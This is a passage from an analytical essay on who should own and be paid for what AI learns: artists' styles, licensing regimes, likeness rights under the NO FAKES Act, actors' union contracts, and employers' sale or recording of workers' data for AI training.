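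Alsup saw no relevant difference between training a model and teaching a person to write. He compared the authors' complaint to complaining that schoolchildren taught to write well might one day write competing books. Chhabria replied that one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time, which no pupil can do. His answer seems better to me where lost income is the concern, because a pupil takes a few commissions and a model may take most of them. But his reason for treating machines differently is how much they produce, which implies that a small developer whose model few people use has done little wrong.

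A developer could also evade a machine-only right by paying fifty illustrators to imitate the teacher and then training on their pictures. ROSS lost partly because the memos it commissioned followed the wording of Westlaw's headnotes, but the teacher would have no such evidence if the illustrators copied only her style.

A model might also match the teacher's style without training on any pictures by her or her imitators. Suppose a developer trains it entirely on photographs and on paintings too old for copyright, and a customer asks for "flat gouache, long evening shadows, and figures with tiny heads." The results might look just like her work. A right over learning would give her no claim, because the model never learned from her. A right over style would let her sue even if neither the developer nor the customer had heard of her, whereas copyright has never covered independent creation.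 Adobe's requirement of intent would protect people who had never heard of her, but it would leave her without a remedy. As models get better at following descriptions, a right over learning will be worth less to an artist whose style is easy to put into words.

Who would hold the right matters just as much. A record company or picture agency may own the work of thousands of artists whose contracts transfer all their rights. Under US law, an employer also counts as the author of what its employees create at work. If Congress attached a learning right to copyright, the catalog owner would generally collect the fees. It could also train its own model on the catalog and stop hiring some of the artists, who would have no claim against it. A right over style would protect artists no better if they could sign it away, because a new illustrator who needs her first commission is unlikely to refuse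 a standard contract.

European law has a partial solution to this problem. When authors and performers transfer the right to rent out copies of their work, they keep a right to fair payment that they can't waive. A legislature could create the same right for AI training. The artist still couldn't refuse a deal the catalog owner had accepted, but the owner couldn't keep all the money.

*A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, makes a more general argument, close to Lemley's, against letting creators refuse. It reasons that because information is nonrival, the need to pay authors justifies enough income to cover their costs and risks, but not control over everyone who uses their work. It also warns of "rights creep," the tendency of such rights to keep expanding once people can trade them. On this view, one can defend a right to be paid for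 training but not a right to own a style. However, the argument gives less weight to the bargaining power that creators lose when they can't refuse.

### Why freelancers can't simply form a union

One illustrator gains little from refusing to let a model train on her work if it can learn almost as much from everybody else's. Creators usually deal with this problem through collective licensing. A songwriter can join a society such as ASCAP in the United States, which sells radio stations a blanket license to all its members' songs and divides the fees among the members. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering AI companies a similar license to train on its members' music.

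Antitrust law limits what such groups can do in the United States. Employees may bargain together and strike, which is why the musicians' union could stop recording in 1942. Freelancers count as separate businesses, so an agreement among them on prices can be illegal price-fixing. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented poor defendants for as little as $30 an hour and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their pay. Their sympathetic cause didn't exempt them. Blanket licenses have survived because they save buyers thousands of separate negotiations, and because ASCAP's members can still license their songs individually. A joint refusal to license anything to AI companies would give creators the most leverage, but it would be much riskier legally.

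RadicalxChange proposes an antitrust exemption modeled on the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets farmers sell their products through cooperatives without breaking antitrust law. Small dairy farmers faced a few large buyers, much as writers now face a few AI developers. The proposal would let rights holders negotiate as groups with large developers, and either side could go to binding arbitration if talks failed. RadicalxChange says the White House now encourages this change.

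The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) suggests that Congress "consider" letting rights holders negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, but it mentions neither the 1922 law nor arbitration. It adds that any such legislation "should not address when or whether such licensing is required," and states the administration's belief that training on copyrighted material is legal. The law firm Baker Botts says that joint negotiation could raise antitrust concerns without a new law.

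If judges adopt the administration's view of fair use, the exemption could be nearly worthless for anything already on the open web. Writers who negotiate jointly over books that a company may lawfully scan can withhold only future work and material behind a paywall, whereas dairy farmers can withhold the milk itself. Arbitration would help only if the law required developers to take part and accept the result.

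Congress would also have to decide who qualifies. The 1922 law requires a cooperative to operate for its members' mutual benefit, and either to give each member one vote or to limit dividends on capital to 8 percent a year. In 1978 the Supreme Court denied the exemption to an association of chicken companies because some of its members didn't raise any chickens. A similar rule for creative work would exclude catalog owners that only buy rights. A House bill along these lines would let small owners of music negotiate with AI developers as a group and refuse deals as a group (Legilist, *Protect Working Musicians Act of 2026*, 2026). The office of its sponsor, Congresswoman Deborah Ross (2026), argues that independent musicians currently have to accept whatever terms they are offered. The bill went to the House Judiciary Committee in May. RadicalxChange notes that a similar proposal for news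 publishers has repeatedly won committee approval in the Senate but has never reached a vote of the full chamber.

### Payment without permission

Under compulsory licensing, the law lets companies use the work and requires them to pay for it. India has gone furthest in applying this to AI. In December 2025 a government committee proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed and requiring them to pay a share of their revenue to a central nonprofit body. A government-appointed committee would set the rate. Creators could not refuse, and would have to register their works to be paid. Nasscom, which represents India's technology industry, dissented and asked for a broad exception with no payment.

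The European Parliament also wants creators to be paid but rejects a license of this kind. In a nonbinding resolution in March 2026, it called for fair remuneration and voluntary collective licenses in each creative sector, and opposed letting companies train on everything for a flat fee. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would let creators forbid training and charge commercial developers for it. In October 2025, Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception that would allow free training and asked an expert group to look at paid collective licensing. Harfield reports growing opposition to an Australian proposal on AI and copyright in November 2026.

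| Place | Could a creator refuse? | Who would set the price? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | A government-appointed committee | Committee proposal, December 2025 |
| EU | Yes, by opting out | The parties | Current law; Parliament wants stronger payment rules |
| Brazil | Yes | The parties | Passed by the Senate, December 2024 |
| United States | Only if courts reject fair use | The parties, perhaps jointly | White House suggestion to Congress, March 2026 |

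India's plan would reach creators whom no AI company would bother to contact, and it would let small developers train on the same material as large ones. But how well it works depends on the rate, and developers would have strong reasons to lobby the committee that sets it. Musicians and publishers who now sell licenses at high prices could also earn less.

A compulsory license can protect artists from catalog owners better than a free market does, because the law can fix each party's share. When an online radio service in the United States plays a recording under the compulsory license, 50 percent of the fee goes to the owner of the recording, usually a record company, 45 percent to the featured performers, and 5 percent to backing musicians and singers. The collecting body pays performers directly, so a record company can't easily use a contract to take their share.

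Dividing fees for training is harder, because nobody can count how often a model draws on a particular book. The Dutch legal scholar Martin Senftleben has suggested avoiding the problem with a levy on AI systems that produce literary and artistic work. Collecting societies would spend the money on grants and social support for human creators. An illustrator who had lost her commissions could receive help even if no model had been trained on her pictures, much as the musicians' fund of the 1940s hired players who had never made a record. But she would have no property right, and a translator of appliance manuals might not count as a creator.

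## Who owns a person's face and voice?

An actor usually has no copyright in the films she appears in, because the studio owns it. She may still have a likeness right, which American lawyers call the right of publicity. Everybody has a face and a voice, so this right could cover a bus driver as easily as a film star.

### From privacy to property

Two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, proposed a right to privacy in 1890, as gossip newspapers and portable cameras were spreading. A flour company later put a portrait of a teenager, Abigail Roberson, on about 25,000 posters without asking her. New York's highest court rejected her privacy claim in 1902, by four votes to three. The public was outraged, and in 1903 the state legislature prohibited using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

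The 1903 law gave people a right to refuse, but they couldn't easily sell that right. A baseball player who let a company print his picture was only promising not to sue it. This limit mattered in *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953). Haelan had exclusive contracts to put certain players on its gum cards, and Topps used some of the same players' pictures. If the players had only a right to privacy, Haelan had nothing to enforce against Topps. Judge Jerome Frank held that they also had a "right of publicity," which they could grant exclusively to one company. The right became tradable through a case the players weren't parties to, because a company that had bought the use of their pictures wanted to keep out a competitor.

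Courts later extended the right beyond pictures to voices. In 1988 a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford for hiring one of her former backup singers to imitate her in a commercial. A jury awarded her $400,000. Most states now recognize the right in some form, though they disagree about whether it survives the person's death.

### What digital replicas changed

In most of the older cases, a company wanted to use a famous person's appeal to sell something else. A digital replica, a computer-made imitation of an identifiable person's face or voice, can also do that person's job. Ford had to pay a singer to imitate Midler, but software can imitate her in a thousand songs for very little money. A right that mainly affected advertising income therefore now also affects wages.

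Record companies have their own reasons to want a stronger right. In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve," a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. US copyright law prohibits copying a recording but lets anyone imitate how it sounds, so the artists' record company had no obvious claim over the voices. The industry has since lobbied for new likeness laws, several of which let record companies sue. This fits Levmore's less optimistic account of property, in which organized groups obtain rights that benefit them.

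The privacy law that New York passed after Roberson lost can still help people who aren't famous. Anonymous clients on the freelance website Fiverr paid two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, $1,200 and $400 for recordings. The actors allege that the clients worked for Lovo, an AI company that then sold imitations of their voices under other names. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under the privacy law continue.

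### What the NO FAKES Act would create

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give every person a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, whether or not they had ever earned money from either. A replica must be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as a particular person, so an ordinary cartoon of a politician wouldn't count.

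A living person could license the right but not sell it, and creditors couldn't take it, even in bankruptcy. A license could be exclusive, but it would have to be in writing, include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and last no more than ten years. For a child, the limit would be five years, a court would have to approve the license, and it would end when the child turned 18. None of these limits would apply to a license governed by a union contract that deals with digital replicas.

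After a license expired, a company could keep using the replica in authorized works that already included it, on the license's original terms. Suppose a narrator licenses a replica of her voice for audiobooks, and the publisher releases one in the ninth year of the license. If the license didn't limit how long the publisher could sell it, the audiobook could stay on sale for decades, but the publisher would need a new license to make another with the replica.

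Heirs would inherit the right and could sell it. It would last for ten years after a death and could then be renewed for five years at a time, up to 70 years in total. Each renewal would require that somebody had made authorized public use of the person's voice or likeness in the previous two years. The version approved by the committee counts the sale of an old film or record as public use. A film star's estate could therefore renew the right by keeping her films on sale and filing a notice, while a bus driver's family would probably lose it after ten years.

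The bill would impose liability on anyone who knowingly published an unauthorized replica and on anyone who distributed a tool designed mainly to imitate specific people without permission. General-purpose image and voice generators would be exempt. The bill makes exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but these exceptions would not cover sexually explicit replicas.

Online platforms would have to remove a replica after receiving a valid notice. Sites that mainly host users' uploads would also have to block later copies that matched the replica's digital fingerprint, a code that identifies a particular file. Whoever posted the replica could object, but only with a signature witnessed by a notary. The site could then restore the material after 14 days unless the complainant sued. Anyone who knowingly sent a false notice would owe at least $25,000.

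A successful plaintiff would receive either actual losses plus the defendant's profits or the following amount, whichever was larger:

| Who published the replica | Amount |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online platform | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that tried in good faith to follow the rules | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work |

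The fixed amounts matter most to people who aren't famous, who would struggle to prove that an imitation cost them money. A defendant who lost would also have to pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which could make a small case worth bringing. But these payments would compensate people for misuse, and nobody could rely on them as income.

### Blocked on the Senate floor

Congress has been considering the NO FAKES Act since a discussion draft in 2023, and the 2026 bill is its fourth appearance, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 18 and sent it to the full Senate (Donaldson, 2026).

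On September 30 Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the bill's main sponsors, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which avoids a formal vote but can be stopped by any one senator. Ted Cruz objected, although he had supported the bill in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that he raised concerns about free speech, including satire and the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill targeted scams and did not threaten free speech. Her Democratic co-sponsor, Chris Coons, called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

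The objection blocked the faster procedure, but the bill can still pass. Its sponsors would need either time for an ordinary debate and vote or a larger bill to attach it to, and the House would also have to agree. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Tennessee, California and Denmark

Tennessee already has a similar law, the ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024 and extended an older likeness statute to cover imitations of a person's voice. It lets people sue the makers of tools designed mainly to produce unauthorized imitations, and lets record companies sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. Unlike the federal bill, Tennessee's statute makes the right freely assignable, so a living singer can sell it permanently.

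California has focused on clauses in employment contracts that let a company use a digital replica for work the performer would otherwise have done in person. Since January 2025, courts there can't enforce such a clause if it doesn't reasonably describe the intended uses and the performer had no proper representation. A performer counts as represented if a lawyer negotiated clearly stated replica terms for her or her union's contract covers replicas. The rule lets an unrepresented actor get out of a vague clause, but it doesn't stop her from accepting very low pay for a clearly described use. For 70 years after a performer's death, a second California law generally requires a company to get permission from the heirs before using a replica of the performer in a film or recording.

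The federal bill would override some state laws on replicas in films, songs and other expressive works. It would exempt laws that existed on January 2, 2025, one day after California's rules took effect, so both states could keep their current laws.

Denmark's government took a different approach in 2025, when it proposed using copyright law to protect everyone against realistic digital imitations. Sharing an imitation of someone's face or voice would require that person's consent, and protection would last for 50 years after death. A separate provision would protect performances. Parody and satire would remain legal. The government planned for the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. Jakob Engel-Schmidt, then the culture minister, defended the plan by saying people have a right to their own bodies, voices and facial features. The plan was closer to Roberson's complaint than to Haelan's,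 because it was mainly about letting people refuse and had little to do with giving them something to sell.

### What the actors' union won

American film and television actors won rules on digital replicas through a 118-day strike in 2023, before Congress had voted on any. On the day their union, SAG-AFTRA, called the strike, its chief negotiator accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for one day, and use the scans forever. The studios denied this and said their proposal let them use a scan only in the film they had hired the actor for.

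Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio needs an actor's consent to create a replica with her participation, and has to describe how it will use the replica. If the studio uses the replica in the film it was made for, in scenes that would have taken the actor four days, it pays her for four days. At the minimum daily rate in the contract's final year, about $1,246, that comes to just under $5,000. Using the replica in another film requires new consent and a separate negotiation over pay. A studio can also build a replica from existing footage without hiring the actor. It generally needs her consent for that too, but the contract sets no minimum payment.

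Background actors, who fill the crowd behind the main cast, have weaker protection. The studio must get their consent and pay them for time spent being scanned. If it later uses a scan in a speaking or other principal role, it owes the actor the daily minimum for that role, instead of the usual background rate of about $224. A studio also can't use scans to avoid hiring the required number of union background actors, which is 85 for a feature film. But once it has hired those 85 for a crowd of 5,000, it can generate the rest by computer.

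Paying by the day removes much of the financial reason to replace an actor with her own replica, because the studio still owes her wage, though it might save on travel or sets. A likeness right alone would not do this. But the rule depends on the union's ability to strike, and replicas could weaken strikes by letting production continue without the actors. After a strike that lasted almost eleven months, video game performers won a contract in 2025 that lets them suspend consent for new material from their replicas during a strike.

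SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract ran until June 30, 2026. Before negotiating its successor, the union began discussing a fee for using AI-generated performers that don't depict real people. Likeness rights do very little to protect actors from losing work to these performers.

### Can a company own somebody else's identity?

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, objects to the transferable right that *Haelan* helped create. In a 2012 article, she argued that the right of publicity should be inalienable, because if a person can transfer it, somebody else can end up controlling that person's public image. One of her examples was O. J. Simpson, the former football player. A civil jury had found him liable for the deaths of Ronald Goldman and Nicole Brown Simpson, and in 2006 Goldman's father asked a court to give him Simpson's right of publicity to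 help pay the outstanding judgment. The judge refused, but a transfer would have let Goldman's father decide whether Simpson appeared in an advertisement.

Rothman has raised similar concerns about earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act, particularly for young performers, models and student athletes who sign whatever a company gives them. The 2026 bill would address some of these concerns by preventing anyone from buying a living person's right outright or seizing it for a debt, and the ten-year limit would prevent a single license from covering a whole career.

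A company could still get most of what it wanted from an exclusive license. Suppose a 22-year-old singer gives a record company an exclusive ten-year license to all recordings and videos made with her replica. Until she is 32, she might need the company's permission to let anyone else make a replica of her voice. The bill doesn't limit renewals, so the company could ask her to renew before the ten years were over. It could also keep selling what it had already made. The bill also counts a licensee as a "right holder" if the license includes the power to authorize uses, but it doesn't specify whose permission would count if the singer and the company disagreed.

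A fully inalienable right would prevent this, but it might also prevent the singer from making money. Few advertisers would build a campaign around her voice if she could withdraw permission the next day or license it to a competitor. A compromise would allow only short, nonexclusive licenses for particular projects. The singer would earn less from any one buyer but could keep control of all other uses of her voice.

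A company can own the right outright after the person dies. Authentic Brands Group, a brand-management company, already controls Marilyn Monroe's likeness rights and most of the business built around Elvis Presley. Under the bill, a company that bought a dead actor's replica rights could cast his replica in new films for up to 70 years, and the replica would compete with living actors for roles.

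### The cost to speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil-liberties group, objects mainly to the takedown system. EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) argues that the bill would push platforms to filter anything that might be a replica, and that its penalties for bad-faith takedown requests are too weak. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says several politicians who support the bill have praised it as a way to remove misinformation that embarrasses them, much of which is constitutionally protected speech.

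If a comedian posts a realistic fake video of a senator singing about a broken promise, the senator's staff could send a takedown notice, even though the bill protects satire. If the platform leaves the video up and a court later decides it isn't satire, the platform could owe $25,000 or more. The video would earn it perhaps a few dollars, so removing it is safer. To contest the removal, the comedian would then have to find a notary and consent to being sued in federal court.

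The bill's supporters respond that it contains safeguards. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act*, a statement from the record companies' trade group, points to the bill's process for disputing removals and its protections for libraries and education. It also cites the White House's AI framework, which recommends a federal law on replicas with clear exceptions for parody, satire and news.

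The day before the committee vote, EFF warned that a platform that guessed wrong about satire or news could face penalties of up to $750,000 per work. That is the maximum for a platform that has not made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. The approved bill also limits a registered platform's liability to actual damages if it had an objectively reasonable belief that something wasn't a digital replica. But that limit wouldn't protect a platform that correctly recognized a replica and wrongly judged it to be satire. EFF's example therefore overstates the likely penalty, but platforms would still have an incentive to remove first, as EFF warned.

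The speech problem comes mostly from making platforms liable for what their users post, so a narrower law could avoid much of it. A right that applied only to films, advertisements and commercial recordings would protect most performers' income without covering a comedian's video. It would do less for someone whose ex-boyfriend puts her voice in a humiliating fake, and concern about that sort of harm has helped the bill win support from both parties.

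### What an ordinary face is worth

A likeness right will bring in money only if somebody wants a particular person's face or voice. Suppose a company is deciding whether to use a replica of a real person or an invented one. The most it would pay for the license is

$$p_{\max} = (V - V_0) + c$$

Here $V$ is the product's value with the real person's replica, $V_0$ is its value with an invented performer, and $c$ is the extra cost of creating the invented performer. Suppose a commercial with an invented narrator is worth $100,000 and the narrator costs $50 to create. If a star's voice would raise the commercial's value to $2 million, the company would pay her up to $1,900,050. An unknown actor's voice would add no value over the invented narrator's, so the company would pay him at most $50.

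Scattered reports show a gap in what people are paid for the use of their likeness. In 2023 *The Information* reported that Meta was paying one celebrity as much as $5 million over two years to appear as an AI chatbot character, for about six hours of work in a studio. In 2025 Adam Coy, an actor in New York, told the news agency AFP that he had licensed his face and voice to a company for a year for $1,000. His likeness later appeared in videos as a man from the future predicting disasters.

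These are individual anecdotes, and no public register records what people earn from licensing replicas, so nobody can calculate a typical income. Reports of celebrities' earnings also tend to combine likeness with other sources, such as music royalties. One exception is a 2021 tax ruling in which the US Tax Court valued Michael Jackson's name and likeness, separately from his songs, at about $4.2 million on the day he died. The tax authority had argued for $161 million. Scandals had damaged his reputation and lowered the figure, but it is still small for one of the best-known people in the world.

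During the 2023 strike, SAG-AFTRA said that only about 14 percent of its members earned the $26,470 a year needed to qualify for its health insurance. That figure covers income from acting rather than from likenesses, so it gives only a rough idea of how many actors have a name worth selling. Still, if most professional actors can't earn that much by performing, their replicas probably won't earn them a living either.

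College sports offer a larger test of likeness rights. American college athletes have been able to sell the use of their name, image and likeness since July 2021. Some stars signed large advertising deals, but much of the money came from groups of donors who wanted good players to join or stay with their team. These donors were in effect paying for athletic work. In 2025 a legal settlement allowed colleges to pay athletes directly. Many athletes earned likeness money because somebody wanted them to play, and displaced workers would not have that demand for their work.

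### Performers who resemble nobody

In September 2025 a Dutch producer, Eline Van der Velden, announced that talent agents were interested in Tilly Norwood, an "actress" her company had generated with AI. SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was a character made by a program trained on countless performers' work without permission or pay. But if the character doesn't look or sound like any identifiable person, no performer can use a likeness right to stop it. The NO FAKES Act covers replicas of particular people, so training on an actor's performances wouldn't violate it if the result resembled nobody. Studios generally own the copyright in those performances.

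Accidental resemblance will be harder to avoid as companies generate more faces. The bill would exempt a company from liability for a purely coincidental resemblance only if the person had no public recognition or her likeness had no commercial value, which favors famous people. A studio could therefore check each invented performer against a database of well-known faces and worry much less about resembling anyone else.

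The 2023 union contract covers some of these cases. A studio needs an actor's permission to prompt an AI system with her name and ask for a recognizable feature, such as her eyes or nose. If the studio uses a wholly synthetic performer where it would otherwise have hired an actor, it has to notify the union and bargain over payment, but the contract doesn't require the union's consent or set a minimum fee. Since June 2026, New York has required advertisers to disclose when they knowingly use a synthetic performer. The penalty for a first violation is $1,000. Disclosure may help actors if customers dislike such advertisements, but advertisers who disclose can still replace actors with synthetic performers.

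Stronger protection against replicas could make this problem worse. If a studio has to pay an actor for every day her replica works but can invent a performer for almost nothing, it has a reason to do so. Stars are safer because audiences come to see them. But audiences could become attached to invented performers, as they have to cartoon characters, which would raise $V_0$ and lower the price of a famous face.

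SAG-AFTRA's proposed fee, which its negotiators nicknamed the "Tilly tax," would make a studio pay the union whenever it used a synthetic performer. If the fee were close to an actor's wage, the studio would save little by using a synthetic performer instead. Like the musicians' fund of the 1940s, the fee would give individual actors nothing to own. The union could also demand it only while studios still wanted to hire enough of its members.

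## Who owns what workers teach a machine?

Most people whose jobs AI might replace have never published a book or sold the use of their face. A company that wants to automate their work needs examples that show which files they open, what they check and when they ask a colleague for help. Their employers usually own the records that contain those examples.

### The file and the skill

Employers generally own what their employees produce at work, along with the computers and email accounts they use. They can also stop departing employees from taking trade secrets, such as a confidential price list. But workers keep their general skill. In 1916 the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement that barred an engineer from working for his employer's competitors for seven years. Lord Shaw, one of the judges, called a worker's skill his own property and not his master's. In *Wexler v. Greenberg*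 (1960), Pennsylvania's highest court let a chemist keep using formulas he had developed for a former employer, partly because they came from his own technical ability.

Suppose a claims handler with fifteen years' experience works for an insurance company and receives a $5,000 claim for damage from a burst pipe. She looks at the photographs before the claim form, notices that a stain on the ceiling is old, searches for earlier claims from the same address, calls the plumber, and offers $3,200. The company owns the file and her letter to the customer. If she moves to a competitor, the file stays, but she takes her ability to spot old stains with her, and the company has to find or train somebody else.

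This division worked because the file contained very little of the skill. It showed that she had offered $3,200 but not what had made her suspicious. If the company records her screen, it also captures the order in which she opened the documents, the corner of the photograph she enlarged, and the search she ran next. With thousands of such recordings from her and her colleagues, the company could train a model to predict what an experienced handler would do. The handler would still have her skill, which is nonrival, but the company would have a working copy of part of it, made from records it already owned.

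The copy can lower her pay even if it never does her whole job. If a beginner's mistakes would cost the company $20,000 a year more than hers, the company has reason to pay her up to $20,000 more than a beginner. If using the model cuts that difference to $2,000, most of her premium can disappear. A screen recording leaves out what she was thinking on the phone to the plumber, so it is uncertain how much of her judgment a model could learn this way. But AI companies want the data. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI, said in 2024 that there was no existing pool of valuable data on how people carry out tasks, and that AI developers would have to produce it.

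### Meta records its staff

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes an internal memo in which Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, looked forward to AI agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. When an employee asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could on a company laptop. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. The same week, it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. The recordings were too new to have made those jobs unnecessary, but the timing gave employees reason to worry about the agents they were helping to build.

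More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the program. In early June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). WIRED reported in *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* that an engineer warned later that month that anyone at Meta could open databases of the recorded material. Meta said it had no sign of improper access but suspended the program while it investigated. It wouldn't say how long the suspension would last, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*.

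In July, 26 employees sued Meta, alleging that it used AI systems and keystroke monitoring to target people on medical or parental leave for layoffs (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). They have yet to prove this, but the suit illustrates the risk that an employer could use detailed work records to judge individuals as well as to train a model.

The employees' protest won them some control over the recording but no payment for it. Many of them build or maintain Meta's products and are expensive to replace, so workers with less bargaining power might not have won even the pause button.

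### Ten million dollars for an airline's inboxes

Employers can also sell the records they already have. Spirit Airlines stopped flying on May 2, 2026, and put its remaining property up for auction. The bidding rules listed takeoff slots, a hangar, spare engines, flight simulators and a catchall category for "other intangible assets," according to the law firm Patterson Belknap's *AI Companies Find Value in Bankrupt Companies*. In August Google won the auction for Spirit's internal data with a $10 million bid. Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI, came second with $7.5 million, according to Willing (2026), in *Google's Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*.

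The Spirit data auctioned to Google includes about 100 million emails, 500 million chat messages, 20.6 million shared documents and 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, according to Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026). Novaknown calculates that the $10 million price comes to roughly 1.7 cents a message. The people who wrote the messages would get nothing. Lenders would be paid first, and executives stood to receive bonuses tied to the sale. If each employee record represents one person, dividing the $10 million equally would give each of them a single payment of about $57.

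Google said it was buying only part of the data and that another company would first remove all personal information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The flight attendants' union still objected, and Gizmodo quotes the argument that records without names can show which crew bases filed grievances and what employees told each other about their union. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, add in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* that the sale agreement mentions consumers' privacy but not employees'.

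In November the flight attendants and other unions withdrew their objections after winning limits on what the sale would include and stronger safeguards for removing identities, according to Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google*. The reported terms include no payment to workers. Even with names removed, a model can still learn how an airline reschedules its crews after a storm, and that kind of know-how is what makes the messages worth buying.

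Smaller companies are doing the same. Forbes' *AI's New Training Data* describes how the chief executive of the captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of chat messages, emails and task records when it closed. SimpleClosure, which handled the closure, told Forbes that it had processed nearly 100 such deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. That averages little more than $10,000 a company, so each person would receive little if founders had to share it with everyone who had written a message.

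### Privacy laws and union contracts

No federal law in the United States gives workers a general right to refuse this kind of recording or to share in the proceeds. New York requires employers to tell new employees about electronic monitoring, but those who object may have to find another job. Since 2023, California's privacy law has let employees tell a large company not to sell their personal information. But the law doesn't cover properly de-identified data, so an employer can often avoid it by removing the names.

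The Seattle Times' *Companies are selling worker data to train AI* reports on a Washington State bill that would limit sales of worker data. It also mentions EPIC's warning to the Spirit court that employers who can sell this data will collect as much as they can and keep it indefinitely. Giving workers a share of the price might not prevent that, since an employer that keeps most of the money still profits from recording more.

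Workers in Europe have stronger protection. Platformer reports that Meta could not use its recording program there because of privacy and labor laws. European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given, because a person who depends on a wage can't easily say no to an employer. In Germany, an employer must also get the agreement of the works council, which staff elect, before introducing technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides. German workers therefore have something close to a collective right to refuse, although an individual can't sell it.

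American unions can negotiate similar limits, but they represent only about 6 percent of private-sector workers. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* surveys members whose contracts cover such technology. These clauses mostly govern how managers may monitor or discipline workers, not who owns the records. In 2023 hotel workers in Las Vegas won severance of $2,000 per year of service for anyone who loses a job to new technology. A housekeeper with ten years' service would get $20,000, whether or not anyone had trained a machine on her work. Unions elsewhere are still trying to get AI provisions into their contracts. Public-sector unions in Ontario raised the issue in their 2026 talks, but an arbitration ruling showed how strongly employers were resisting, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions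 push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

### Experts by the hour

Some workers are paid specifically to teach AI. A former banker might build a spreadsheet for a company merger, explain each step, and write criteria for grading a model's attempt at the same task. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour for work like this. The same month, Mercor said it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $85 an hour on average, for a total of more than $1.5 million a day.

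The average income of Mercor's contractors appears to be much lower than the hourly rate suggests. Divided equally among 30,000 contractors, $1.5 million a day is $50 each, or about 35 minutes of work at $85 an hour. Some of them presumably worked full days while many others had no project. Companies publish little about how long projects last, but projects can end abruptly. In November 2025, according to press reports, Mercor closed a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people had earned $21 an hour, and offered many of them similar work at $16 an hour.

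Less specialized workers earn even less. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes American data workers who wait unpaid for tasks and lose access to work without a clear reason. The median worker in its survey earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. The survey didn't use a random sample, and a union has reason to look for bad conditions, but the pay is close to the $16 an hour that Mercor offered.

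No large company in this business is known to give contractors a lasting claim on the models they train. Contracts usually transfer everything the contractor produces to the company, which can keep using it after the payments stop.

Employers' ownership of their workers' know-how also limits what the workers themselves can sell. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has asked contractors, through Handshake AI, to upload real documents and spreadsheets from their past and current jobs. Many of those files probably belong to the employer. The claims handler would need the insurance company's permission to sell her old files, though the company can sell them without asking her.

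### When payment costs a creator her sales

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how such payments could leave people less protected from the AI that their data trains. Its model has two creators who sell through one platform, such as a stock-image website. The platform also sells pictures from an AI system that it trains on the creators' work.

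Customers differ in taste, and the two illustrators work in opposite styles. This example uses the numbers in Luo and colleagues' charts, scaled up to 1,000 customers. A customer who exactly shares the weaker illustrator's taste values her picture at $40, and one who exactly shares the stronger illustrator's taste values hers at $70. Each value falls steadily as a customer's taste gets further from the illustrator's. An AI model trained on both illustrators can match anyone's taste, and every customer values its pictures at $55. Without either illustrator's work, the platform's AI is no better than what customers can get elsewhere, so it earns nothing.

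The platform first sets a price $P$ for illustrators' pictures and a price $P_{AI}$ for AI pictures. Illustrators then decide whether to stay. An illustrator who leaves takes her pictures and her training data with her. If the platform has to pay for data, illustrators can also stay but keep their work out of training. Finally, customers buy whichever picture gives them the most for their money, or buy nothing.

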